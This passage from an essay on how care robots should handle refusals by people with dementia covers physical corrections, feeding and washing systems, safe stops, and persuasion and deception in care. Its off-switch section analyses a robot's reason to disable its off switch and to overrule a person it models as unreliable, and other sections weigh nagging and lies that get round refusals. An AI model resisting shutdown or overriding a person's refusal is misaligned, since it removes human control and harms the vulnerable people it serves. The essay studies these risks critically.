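θ is 0 if Anna doesn't care about distance and might be 4 if she cares a lot. The push is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable if θ is 4 as it is if θ is 0. The effort is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If the robot initially gave a 10% probability to θ being 4 rather than 0, the push raises it to about 27%.

Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights takes too much computing for an arm that has to react at once. The researchers therefore store a single best estimate and adjust it after each push:

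new θ = old θ + α × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path).

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the adjustment. If the old estimate is 0 and α is 2, the new estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The robot plans again with this weight and keeps the spoon farther from Anna's face for the rest of the movement. If she had pulled the spoon closer, the difference would have been negative and the weight would have fallen.

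By contrast, treating a push as a disturbance amounts to assuming that the push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from it about the person's wishes.

But the method has a serious gap in handling refusals, because the software bends the path without moving either end. That was reasonable for the researchers' robot, which carried cups to a fixed destination. If the destination is Anna's mouth, she can't change it by pushing the arm away, and the arm will learn to reach her mouth by a wider route. To respond to a refusal, the robot also needs to allow for the possibility that she doesn't want the spoon at all. Even then, learning from her refusal may not be enough to respect it, as the next section discusses.

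### Trials with cups

Losey and colleagues first tested their method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34 and all with technical backgrounds. A robotic arm carried a cup incorrectly, for example by tilting it, holding it too high or passing it over a laptop, and the participants pushed the arm to correct it. In one condition the arm learned from their pushes, and in the other it gave way and then resumed its old path.

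The learning robot needed significantly less force and contact time, and it came closer to the desired movement. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They didn't find it significantly more predictable. One said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode". That could be a problem in care, because someone who pushes a robot away needs to know what it will do next.

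The second study, with 12 people aged 18 to 30, examined accidental corrections. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the robot may learn that they want it tilted. The researchers compared a robot that updated every weight after a push with one that updated only the weight for the feature that had changed most. Updating one weight at a time gave better results when both height and tilt were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it protected the tilt weight but learned the height less accurately. Participants thought the robot that updated one weight was less likely to learn the wrong thing. Accidental corrections are probably a bigger problem for people with tremor or spasticity, whose pushes may unintentionally change several features at once.

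A series of pushes can also mean something that no single push does. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, give the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can correct only one arm at a time, so she may briefly squeeze the bag while moving an arm away from an obstacle. A robot that interprets this push alone could learn that she wants the bag squeezed. In their experiments, people were best able to convey what they wanted when the robot considered their corrections together. Similarly, if a person pushes a spoon away four times, each push alone looks like a request for a slightly different route, but together they look much more like a refusal.

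### When nothing explains the push

Losey and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right list of features, and acknowledge that real tasks will have more features than the two or three in their studies. Anna might push because the potato smells bad or the metal arm frightens her. If neither reason is on the list, the software will choose the closest listed explanation, even though it is wrong.

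Suppose a feeding robot's software considers only two explanations for a woman's resistance, that she wants the spoon to take a shorter route or that she wants it to stay farther from her face, and starts with both equally likely. She pushes straight back against the spoon. The probability of such a push is 0.001 under the first explanation and 0.003 under the second. Both explanations fit the push very poorly, but the probabilities assigned to them must add up to one, so the software now gives the second 75%.

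A designer can avoid this false confidence by adding a third explanation, "something else", under which every push has the same modest probability, say 0.05. If the software initially gives this explanation only a 5% chance, Anna's push raises that to about 57%. A sideways push that strongly suggested she wanted more distance, with a probability of 0.2 if she did, would instead lower it to under 3%.

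The robot should then lower its confidence in its plan as well as in its interpretation of the push. Otherwise, it might learn nothing from a push it can't explain and return to its old path, as if the push were a disturbance. That may be acceptable with a cup of coffee, but with a spoon, "something else" includes "I don't want this", and 57% is far above the 5% threshold for stopping in the earlier example.

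### Feeding

Robots usually don't wait to be pushed before offering food. Some feed at fixed intervals or wait for a button press, and many wait for an open mouth. An open mouth can be a misleading cue, as described earlier, and an awkward one, because the person may have to turn to the camera and open her mouth wide in the middle of a conversation. In some systems, the arm then completes its approach whatever she does next.

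Human carers also watch for chewing, talking and glances at the food. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) used a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat to pick up similar cues. Its model predicts the time until the next bite from one second of data at a time. The arm stops if the prediction is above a threshold and otherwise moves towards the mouth. The user can adjust the threshold to make the robot more or less assertive. At the middle setting, the arm moves whenever the model predicts a bite within six seconds.

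The training data came from 14 people without motor impairments, who sat strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. Six controlled the robot's approach with a button. The other eight thought the robot was working by itself, but a researcher was controlling it.

The model's predictions for people outside its training data were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. At the middle setting, its stop and go commands matched the choices of the people with the button about 67% of the time. A robot that always moved would have matched them 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched about 60%. However, several moments can be acceptable for a bite, so users' opinions are probably a better test.

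Fifteen people without motor impairments, aged 19 to 28, compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that fed them every 45 seconds. When they ate alone, 13 said that WAFFLE's timing was right on average, compared with nine for the open-mouth robot and none for the fixed-interval robot. When they ate in company, eight said this of WAFFLE and eight of the fixed-interval robot, though 87% of participants preferred WAFFLE overall. One complained that it was "smothering me with food" when they wanted to talk.

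The researchers then tried WAFFLE, without a comparison method, at home with a man who had a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Both liked it, though he chose the least assertive setting and she the most assertive. She said it was better than her carers, some of whom offered food while she was talking.

WAFFLE predicts when someone who wants to eat will be ready for the next bite, not whether she wants to eat. Speaking, chewing and large head movements pause the arm, while keeping the head fairly still lets it continue. If Anna turned to the window, the arm would probably stop, but it might start moving again if she then kept her head still. Someone who freezes in fear could look just like someone waiting for the next bite. The model always predicts a time until the next bite and has no separate output for "no more".

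In the home trials, the arm completed its approach once it came within five centimetres of the mouth. The researchers added this rule because people in the earlier trial had opened their mouths in anticipation, and this had stopped the robot. The arm kept its other safety features, but the wearable sensors could no longer stop it in the last few centimetres, where a late refusal matters most. A better rule for Anna might ignore a small jaw movement at that point but still stop the arm if she turned her head or pushed it away.

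People who need help with eating also want several ways to control the robot. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people with physical disabilities to imagine a robot helping them in a restaurant. Participants described scenes aloud, and software turned their descriptions into pictures. One wanted buttons for days when she felt well and more help choosing when she was tired. Others suggested eye gaze, head movements or speech. Participants wanted the robot to respond discreetly, perhaps with a beep, and to show a light or make a sound before it moved. One thought an aide who knew the person well should be able to correct the robot.

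These requests are sensible, but the people who made them could explain them in words and had not used the imagined robot. When a person has several ways to say yes, it also becomes more important that they can use any one of them to say no. If Ruth signals stop with her finger switch, the arm shouldn't continue because she is still looking at the soup.

### Washing

A robot that washes a person in bed may touch them in several places at once. As it reaches to wipe their upper arm, its forearm may rest on their chest and its elbow on their shoulder. Reducing the pressure on the chest may increase it on the shoulder. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that learns which of these contacts matters most to the person.

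They started with a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of whom had mobility limitations or disabilities. It asked where, among 37 regions of the body, they would accept a robot's touch. For practical help, they most often chose the arms, hands and back, and rarely the buttocks or genitals. The researchers used these answers to set a comfort limit for each region:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose the region / how often they chose the most popular one).

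If a region's pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular region, its comfort limit is 35 newtons. A region that nobody chose would have a limit of zero. But the controller ranks its goals, which include following the planned path, so it may still exceed a limit that ranks low. The survey average may also be wrong for a particular person. Someone who chose her back in a questionnaire may hate having a robot touch it, or may tolerate it only until she gets tired.

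The person can then correct the robot aloud. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software records a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. The robot moves to a safe position, tries different priorities in a simulation of her body and its own, and resumes when it has found better ones. This way, it doesn't have to test each new setting on her.

Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system in a bed-bathing task, and seven preferred it to a controller that prioritized whichever limit it was exceeding most. In a separate test with 11 people aged 21 to 28, ten preferred describing their discomfort to giving a number in newtons.

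The feedback has only four settings for force: much less, slightly less, slightly more and much more. None of them means "stop washing me". If a woman cries out because she doesn't want a machine near her breasts, the system might record a request for much less force there, withdraw, recalculate and come back more gently. Withdrawing to a safe position would be a good response to her refusal if the robot then asked whether to continue and stayed there until she or a carer answered. Someone who can't say where it hurts needs other ways to object, such as pulling away.

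### Standing up

To get up from a chair, a person leans forward until her weight is over her feet. A carer who pulls before then can frighten or injure her. Experienced carers explain what they are about to do, press gently on the person's back and check that she is moving with them before they lift.

In *Monitoring the Mental State of Cooperativeness for Guiding an Elderly Person*, Bell and Asada (2021) give cooperativeness a value of +1 if the person moves in the direction of a push or a spoken instruction, −1 if she moves against it, and 0 if she doesn't respond. Their model separates the movement that the push causes from the movement she makes herself, because a frail person may bend under the push whether or not she agrees.

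For example, a gentle push might move a completely passive person forward by two centimetres. If Anna moves six centimetres, she has contributed four and is probably cooperating. If she doesn't move at all, she is resisting by two centimetres, although a camera would only show her sitting still. The researchers estimate her cooperativeness with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements. In one illustration, they read the estimate 0.7 seconds after the cue and count anything between −0.3 and +0.3 as unresponsive.

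They tested the idea in the same 25 trials with each of four healthy young adults. Participants read on a card whether to be cooperative, unresponsive or uncooperative, and a human experimenter gave the pushes and instructions. The researchers thought they didn't need older participants at this stage because they were testing the mathematics. That is reasonable, but the trials can't show how Anna would respond. She might need several seconds to understand what someone wants, or lean back because she is afraid of falling.

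A robot should lift a person only after they show clear signs of cooperation. If they don't respond, it should wait or call someone. It should also speak before touching them, because a push to test whether they agree to help is already a touch.

### Volunteers who had nothing to refuse

Acted reluctance is a problem in other studies too. Losey and colleagues chose the correct movement themselves and showed it to participants, because they couldn't know what each person wanted. The WAFFLE volunteers had agreed to eat. These designs make results easier to compare, but none of the participants were trying to make the robot leave them alone.

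The Losey, WAFFLE and PrioriTouch studies tested physical robots with 72 people, counting each test separately. Two took part because they had motor impairments. The papers don't describe any participant as having dementia or profound intellectual disability. The results may not carry over to people who can't shout if a robot hurts them, though it makes sense to start with people who can.

Grabbing, one of the behaviours on the Resistance-to-Care scale, shows why. If Anna grabbed the feeding arm in fright, she might pull it towards her. A robot using the update rule above would then give less weight to distance from her face and bring the spoon closer.

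### Announcing a touch

If a robot puts its hand on Anna's shoulder without warning, she can't refuse until it has touched her. To refuse beforehand, she has to know early enough to react that it will touch her, and where.

Speech can leave it unclear where a robot is about to touch someone. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the robot's surface as a display. Before the robot touches someone's upper arm, its hand shows a live picture of that arm. A small portrait of a robot or a person shows which of them is supposed to make contact. Seven experts helped refine the design in virtual reality. In a later virtual reality test, 12 people understood the coming touch faster and more accurately than when a robot used gestures and gaze.

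This might not help Anna, because the design relies on people recognising their own bodies in a mirror, and some people with dementia lose that ability. A picture of an arm on a robot's hand might add to her confusion. It may work better to show her the flannel, say "arm" and wait, or to let her hold the flannel first. A person with little sight needs a sound or a familiar phrase.

The robot has to announce a touch early enough for the person to refuse it. Suppose Anna takes four seconds to notice and understand the announcement and two more to pull away, and the robot takes 1.5 seconds to detect this and stop. In those 7.5 seconds, a robot hand moving at 10 centimetres a second covers 75 centimetres, so the robot has to announce the touch from at least that far away or wait before it approaches. Ruth could use her switch sooner, but only if the robot has told her what she would be refusing.

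### Stopping without hurting anyone

Once a robot is holding or supporting someone, freezing may be the wrong way to stop. If Anna's hand is halfway down a sleeve the robot is holding, freezing traps her with her shoulder at its current angle. If the robot instead pulls its arm straight back to a standard resting position, it could twist her shoulder further. If the robot has half-raised her from a chair, freezing leaves her in a tiring crouch, and letting go could make her fall.

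Each stage of a task therefore needs its own safe state, a position the robot can reach without causing further harm and in which the person can wait. The examples below are illustrations that someone qualified would have to check for each person and machine.

| Stage | Danger if the robot freezes | Possible safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon approaching | Little, if it is clear of her face | Hold still, then move away |
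| Spoon in the mouth | She may hit it when she turns her head | Give way sideways and withdraw slowly |
| Robot's forearm across her chest | It keeps pressing on her | Lift off, then move away from the body |
| Hand halfway down a sleeve | The sleeve traps her arm | Go slack, release the fabric and call a carer |
| Half-raised from a chair | She may tire or fall | Lower her if the seat is still under her, otherwise support her and call a carer |

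A binding stop can still apply in all these cases. It requires the robot to abandon the task and go to the nearest safe state, even if that means moving a little further. But the robot shouldn't finish the task on the pretext of safety. Sliding the sleeve up to Anna's shoulder may be quicker than releasing it, but that would dress her against her will.

If someone resists near the end of a lift, helping her finish standing may be safer than lowering her. The robot should therefore check for cooperation just before she leaves the seat, while she can still refuse by staying where she is. If she refuses later and the robot has to help her upright, it should keep her steady until a carer arrives and not start walking her to the bathroom.

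## Must a system obey a refusal, or may it weigh it and persuade?

After a robot has stopped safely, it can leave the person alone, try to change her mind, or carry on because the care seems to matter more than her objection. Medicines make this choice especially hard because she may push away every tablet with the same gesture, whether missing it would do no harm or could put her in hospital.

### Weighing a refused tablet

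Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think a robot should weigh a refusal against the patient's health. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they describe programming a small humanoid robot called Nao to remind people to take their medicine. It could walk up to a patient, bring the tablets and talk to him, and if he refused, it could email an overseer, usually a doctor.

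The robot had three duties: to make sure the patient benefited from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect his autonomy. These are prima facie duties, meaning each holds unless another outweighs it. Reminding a patient too often or reporting him too soon violates his autonomy.

The couple used machine learning to work out how the duties should balance. In an earlier prototype, they scored each action on each duty from −2, for a severe violation, to +2. They gave the program four cases in which a health worker must either accept a patient's refusal or try again to change his mind, with the answers they believed ethicists agreed on. The program found a rule that fitted all four cases and also gave the accepted answer in the 14 other cases the scoring allowed. Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting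 it would cause either any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

In *Robot Be Good*, the rule no longer mentions whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare, so it could challenge even a patient who fully understood the risk. But the challenge is mild, because the robot can only remind the patient again or notify the overseer, and can't force him to take anything.

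The doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long each would take. Suppose a man refuses a heart tablet at noon, and missing it could do 2 units of harm over eight hours. If the harm score rises steadily, it reaches 1 at four o'clock. If the robot emails the doctor at a score of 1, it has four hours in which it may remind the man but won't report him. If he refuses a vitamin pill that does little good and that he can safely miss, the score never reaches 1, and the robot accepts his refusal.

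According to the news site AZoRobotics, the robot backs off if the patient refuses a medicine such as a painkiller, but may insist or report the refusal if the patient can't live without the medicine. But someone who can't tell anyone she is in pain may depend on painkillers more than most people do, and a doctor would have to enter that information.

The doctor enters only information about the medicine, so the calculation comes out the same whether the man mutters "later" or screams and hides under a blanket. Anderson and Anderson also assume the patient is a competent adult, which describes Ruth but not Anna. They say machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. Ethicists do disagree about refusals in dementia, so by this standard the robot shouldn't decide by itself how long to keep reminding Anna.

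### The off-switch game

A robot that weighs benefits can sometimes do better by letting people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the worry that a machine with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or tell her its plan and let her allow or stop it.

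Say a robot is about to wash Anna's hair. There is a 70% chance that this would do her good, worth +2, and a 30% chance that it would hurt or frighten her, worth −3. If the robot simply goes ahead, the expected value is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5.

If the robot lets Anna decide and she always judges correctly, she accepts the good washes and refuses the bad ones. The expected value is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot does better by deferring to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out to be good or bad.

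Now suppose that Anna judges rightly only with probability q, whether the wash would be good or bad for her. Deferring is worth

0.7 × q × 2 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 3 = 2.3q − 0.9.

If q is 0.8, that comes to 0.94, still much better than going ahead. It drops to 0.5 when q is about 0.61, and at any lower q the robot does better by ignoring her.

Such a robot could take note of her refusal and still overrule it. If q is 0.6 and Anna refuses, the chance that the wash would do her good falls from 70% to 61%. At 61% the expected value is still slightly above zero, so the robot washes her hair.

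The more confident the robot is, the more reliable she has to be. If it starts out 90% sure that the wash would do her good, it should defer only if q is above 0.86. If it is completely sure, it should defer only if she never makes a mistake. For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve, the researchers derive a general formula for the gain from deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

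Here μ is the average value the robot expects, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value to her rises. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot has very little uncertainty or her choices hardly depend on what is good for her, the first term shrinks and the gain can become negative.

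Making the robot more uncertain about what people want can also make it less useful, since a robot with no information about their wishes can't choose anything useful to offer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot must be uncertain enough to accept being stopped, but not so uncertain that it becomes too inefficient to help.

### Who counts as a reliable judge?

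Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem of unreliable humans with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. This distinction protects Ruth, but it seems to group Anna with the toddler. If a system models people with dementia as unreliable, it loses its reason to defer to them, and they are also the people least able to complain that the model is wrong.

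But Anna's reliability depends on what she is judging. She may know better than anyone that the water is too hot, yet have no idea whether unwashed hair will lead to a scalp infection. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, account for part of this. They object that the 2017 analysis treated an irrational human as someone who picks whatever is worst for her, which hardly anybody does. In their model, people make mistakes mainly when two options are of nearly equal value to them. A person choosing between risottos with slightly different amounts of butter may answer almost at random, but she will reliably reject one that she finds disgusting. They still find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

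If Anna is like the risotto eater, a robot should trust her strongest refusals most. This is only partly true of dementia, since she may also fight off something harmless that she has mistaken for something else. Even then her fear is real, and it is one of the effects the wash would have on her.

The robot's model of her preferences may also leave out something that matters to her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot obeys less than it should if its model of a person's preferences is missing features, and obeys more if the model contains irrelevant ones. A hair-washing robot that considers only cleanliness and water temperature can't represent a fear of having water poured over her face, so it would attribute her refusal to poor judgement.

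A designer could count being overruled as a harm in itself. Suppose q is 0.5, so Anna refuses half the time, and each overruled refusal harms her by 1 unit. Going ahead regardless is now worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, compared with 0.25 for deferring, so the robot defers. But if it became more than 80% sure that the wash would do her good, it would overrule her again.

The game shows a weakness in any design that makes a robot's obedience depend on its estimate of the person's judgement. It is theoretical, though, and its numbers don't predict how a care robot will behave.

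### The case for a binding stop, and against it

A binding stop doesn't depend on q. If Anna refuses, the robot stops washing her hair, whatever it has calculated about her judgement. On the numbers above, with q at 0.5 and no extra penalty for overruling her, this loses 0.25 units on average. But it protects her when the robot is wrong about the benefit or about her, and it is much easier for carers to check, because they can see whether the robot stopped but not whether it was right to put q at 0.58.

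The case against a binding stop is much stronger when harm is grave. Suppose the robot is offering Anna a tablet that could prevent a dangerous seizure, worth +100 with probability 0.7, and everything else stays the same. Giving it to her regardless would be worth about 69, while deferring at a q of 0.5 would be worth about 35. The exact scores are debatable, but no plausible change would make the difference trivial. Or she might walk out of the front door in a nightdress in January and push away the robot when it tries to guide her back. If the robot obeys and does nothing else, she could die of cold.

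How much harm a stop does depends on what happens afterwards. If the tablet can wait four hours and a nurse can come within one, little is lost if the robot stops and calls her. She can find out whether Anna dislikes the taste, can't swallow the tablet or is afraid of the machine. Whether she may then go ahead against Anna's will depends on her authority and on legal limits on force, but she can at least investigate before anyone uses force.

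The Andersons' robot already comes close to this arrangement. It weighs harm when deciding whether to remind the patient again and when to tell the doctor, but it never makes him take a tablet he refuses. A hair-washing robot could likewise always stop when the person refuses, and use the seriousness of the harm to decide how quickly to call someone.

That leaves emergencies in which nobody can arrive in time. In the January case, the robot could follow Anna at a distance, bring a coat and keep calling for help, all without holding her. If people decide that it may do more, such as close a gate to a busy road, they should specify the danger and the permitted action beforehand and review every use. That would be easier to defend than letting the robot weigh every refusal in case one involves an emergency.

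### What people want from a care robot

An article on Robohub, a robotics website, argued that designers should ask potential users about such cases instead of relying on academics, engineers and lawmakers. It invited readers to judge the case of Annie, an elderly woman who lives at home with a care robot and one day refuses her medication. Researchers have since put similar cases to much larger groups.

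For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first ran a field study in nine Finnish residential homes, where an anthropologist interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 about their hopes and fears concerning nursing robots. Autonomy and trust emerged as central worries. The team then ran four experiments with a total of 2,150 participants, who read about a doctor ordering a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse obeyed in some versions and respected the patient's refusal in others.

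People preferred the nurse who disobeyed the doctor, whether human or robot. When the nurse obeyed and used force, they were more accepting of a human than a robot. Belief that robots are incompetent did not explain this pattern, which held whether or not the patient later died of an unrelated cause and whether or not machines had also given the orders.

That is fairly good evidence that people don't want robots to medicate patients by force. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, and the participants were judging a story rather than being patients themselves. Laakasuo and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally disapproved of a care robot violating a patient's autonomy. Their ratings varied with whether the robot repeated its request or gave the medicine by force, and with how serious the patient's condition was.

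A later experiment, with 524 people mainly from Brazil and Portugal, used a version of the story without force. Participants read about Lena, a nurse or nursing robot in 2035, whose patient refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, then either respects the patient's decision or says that the patient will have to take it. Participants found it more acceptable when Lena respected the decision, and they thought her warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than when she insisted. A manufacturer that wants its robot to seem competent may therefore have a reason to make it insist, even though people find this less acceptable. The patient in the story had no cognitive problems, and participants might have answered differently about someone like Anna.

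Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. They held interviews and focus groups with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Everyone agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before the benefit of therapy. But unlike the residents, the caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all stressed that the robot should try to motivate a resident before finally accepting a no. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide".

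A therapist said that staff always try "at least twice", and that knowing when to say two more sentences takes a sense of nuance that a robot might lack. Some relatives wanted the robot to show a certain authority, as long as it was polite. A few participants would have let it use personal information, such as progress in therapy, to motivate residents, though one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way.

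Five residents are too few to show what residents in general want, and those who didn't ask for encouragement may not object to it. The difference is still worth taking seriously, because the groups that wanted persuasion wouldn't be subject to it themselves. The residents were more interested in choosing what the robot did for them. One didn't want to deal with the robot every day. Others wanted to walk back from therapy alone, but this worried some caregivers, who said safety should come first in that case.

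### How far may anyone persist?

Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, recommends that professionals accept a refusal by default. A shower, for example, can often wait until tomorrow. But if the care is essential for survival, health or hygiene, can't wait and has no alternative, he thinks they may try to overcome the refusal. They and the close family should first agree that this is in the person's best interests and take her earlier preferences into account. He lists eight methods for overcoming a refusal, in order of increasing pressure.

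| Method | Example | When he would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explaining at the person's level | Enough for many people with mild dementia |
| Rephrasing | "This is fine, isn't it?" | As above |
| Rational persuasion | Giving reasons for eating | As above |
| Nudging | Proposing a look at the roses to get someone outdoors | Acceptable, as she can still say no |
| Incentive | Ice cream after the shower | Mild or moderate dementia, with stronger offers in some severe cases |
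| Appeal to authority | "This is doctor's orders" | Some cases of more advanced dementia |
| Deception | Crushing pills into food | Probably not in mild dementia |
| Coercion | Taking someone with a fracture to hospital | Last resort in the most advanced dementia, for urgent and essential care |

The order is useful, but some of the gentler methods are less gentle than they look. Nordgren regards the first three as free of pressure. Yet "This is fine, isn't it?" makes it easier to agree than to refuse, particularly for someone who can no longer follow the conversation and wants to be polite. He also suggests saying "This is just a test", which would be a lie if the carer meant the device to stay. A system could use either phrase thousands of times without anyone noticing how often people agreed because they were confused.

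He is stricter about assistive technology than about ordinary care. People need food and medicine, whereas a tracker or social robot is usually optional, and it would be especially wrong to pressure someone who has to pay for it herself. He still thinks that even deception or coercion might sometimes be justified to install fall detectors for someone who falls very often and can no longer press an alarm button. But he doubts that anyone should hide a GPS tracker in a person's shoes, since a carer or relative could walk with her instead. For robots, he would allow the first four methods and perhaps incentives and appeals to authority, but not deception or coercion, because human carers are a better alternative.

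By this reasoning, Anna needs to eat her lunch, but she doesn't need a robot to feed her. If she turns away, the robot has little justification for pressing her to accept its help, and a carer should offer the food by hand. The question of how hard to press her to eat arises only if she refuses the carer too. A shortage of carers doesn't change what Anna needs, though care homes that buy robots because they are short of staff may find this inconvenient.

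### Explaining, offering again, distracting and nagging

An explanation helps a person make up her own mind. If Ruth refuses a new medicine because she thinks it will make her sleepy, a robot helps her by telling her that it won't, provided this is true. The robot should give her the reasons for and against taking it. Anna may understand less of an explanation, but showing her the flannel and letting her feel the warm water may also help her decide.

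It makes sense to offer food again later because the person may have refused only for the moment, perhaps because they were tired or still chewing. The second offer is most informative if something has changed, such as the time of day, the food or who is offering it. The person should also be free to refuse again, and if they do, the offers should stop for an agreed period.

Nagging is repeating a request when only the person's patience has changed. Suppose Anna doesn't want a bath, and each time the robot asks, there is a 20% chance that she gives in just to make it stop. After five requests, the chance that she has given in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the robot keeps asking until she says yes and records only the yes, anyone reading the log would think she had been willing. The robot should record the refusals too, and staff should be suspicious of a yes that follows four refusals.

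Distraction is harder to judge. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) draws on a study of Norwegian nursing homes in which Øye and Jacobsen identified several kinds of "informal restraint". Staff showed residents photographs during washing to keep them from protesting. They also told white lies, pressured residents, made them offers and threatened to send them back to their rooms. Some seated a resident in a chair so deep and low that she couldn't get up without help.

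Photographs may calm someone who is frightened of the bathroom, and she may then enjoy the wash. They may also distract her just long enough for the carer to finish something she has refused. A robot should therefore stop when she objects, show her the pictures with its hands away from her, and start again only if she seems willing. If she then looks up and pulls her arm back, it has to stop again. The low chair fails this test because it makes her objection useless, and a robot parked across a doorway would do much the same.

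### White lies

Deception goes further than distraction because the person no longer knows what there is to refuse. If a carer crushes a tablet into Anna's yoghurt without telling her, Anna can't refuse the tablet, and when she opens her mouth she is agreeing only to the yoghurt. If she tastes the tablet, she may stop trusting yoghurt as well.

Human carers lie to people with dementia, sometimes for kind reasons. In the early stages, carers are generally advised to remind people of the date and where they are. Later, telling them the truth can be cruel. A woman who asks for her mother and learns that her mother is dead may grieve as if for the first time, so a carer might say that her mother will come tomorrow. Professionals call this therapeutic lying if it is for the person's benefit and not the carer's.

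Cox and colleagues describe two camps on whether robots should do the same. Opponents fear that deception by robots will make people over-dependent and weaken their human relationships and their grasp of reality. Supporters think some deception is necessary, and inevitable once robots take on human characteristics. One proposal would let a robot lie in healthcare only if the lie served the patient's best interests, increased her autonomy, did no harm and was transparent. Cox and colleagues point out that these conditions don't specify which lies a dementia-care robot could tell. It is also hard to see how a lie could be transparent to the patient if it only works when she believes it.

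They don't take a side, but they list several practical problems. A robot would have to distinguish people confused enough to believe a comforting lie from those who would see through it. Lies stop working with repeated use, so the robot would have to keep inventing new ones, and people may not want to give it that freedom. Carers sometimes lie because they are short of time, which is a poor reason to automate the practice. If the lies caused harm, it could be unclear who was liable.

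Some evidence suggests that people become more tolerant with experience. Koh and others found that people involved in nursing homes were uneasy about residents mistaking robot pets for real animals, but that most became comfortable after seeing the pets in use. Cox and his co-authors acknowledge that this finding is difficult to extend to direct lies. One difference is that a resident can stop interacting with a robot cat by putting it down.

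The dispute becomes easier if one separates lies that comfort from lies that get round a refusal. Telling Anna "Your mother is coming tomorrow" may spare her pain and doesn't make her do anything. Telling her that a tablet she has just pushed away is a sweet overrides her refusal without addressing it. A robot that may tell the second kind of lie doesn't have a binding stop in any useful sense, even if it withdraws its arm promptly. Whether it may tell the first kind is still debatable, but it can often avoid doing so. If Anna asks for her mother, the robot can ask what her mother was like, and call a carer if Anna is still upset.

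## Whose instruction prevails when the people around the system disagree?

Anna turns away from the spoon on a robotic feeding arm, and a carer at the next table tells the arm to try again. Anna's daughter has asked the care home never to let it offer a spoonful more than twice. The manager wants lunch over by one o'clock, and the developer has programmed the arm to stop after five offers. Anna is the only one of them being fed, and she probably has no account on the system.

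### Someone else's settings

Families and councils already set up technology for people in Anna's position. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* (Salai, Kirton and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-day trial in the home of a woman with advanced dementia who lived alone. The system used sensors and a recorded human voice to give reminders. Council carers visited twice a day, and her son stayed with her in the mornings and evenings. He consented to the trial for himself and acted as her consultee, someone who advises researchers on behalf of a person who can't consent. After interviewing him, the researchers set the system to speak when his mother entered an area where food was stored, to change what she did there. They interviewed him again at the end.

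The researchers had also consulted a group of 24 people, two of whom had dementia, but in this home they relied on the son. He may have chosen well, but if his mother disliked a voice telling her what to do near her own food, someone else would have had to notice and change the setting.

In another case, a woman told her family she had taken her medication when she hadn't. A professional gave her a voice assistant with a screen so that relatives could "drop in" by video and watch her take it. This saved the family daily phone calls and may have helped her stay at home. But if such a device connects without her answering, she can't refuse the call, and the people who want to watch her probably control the settings.

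### How OpenAI ranks instructions

If a language model interprets the instructions people give a care system, the company that made the model has already decided much about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which rests on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people choose for themselves, and act with care.

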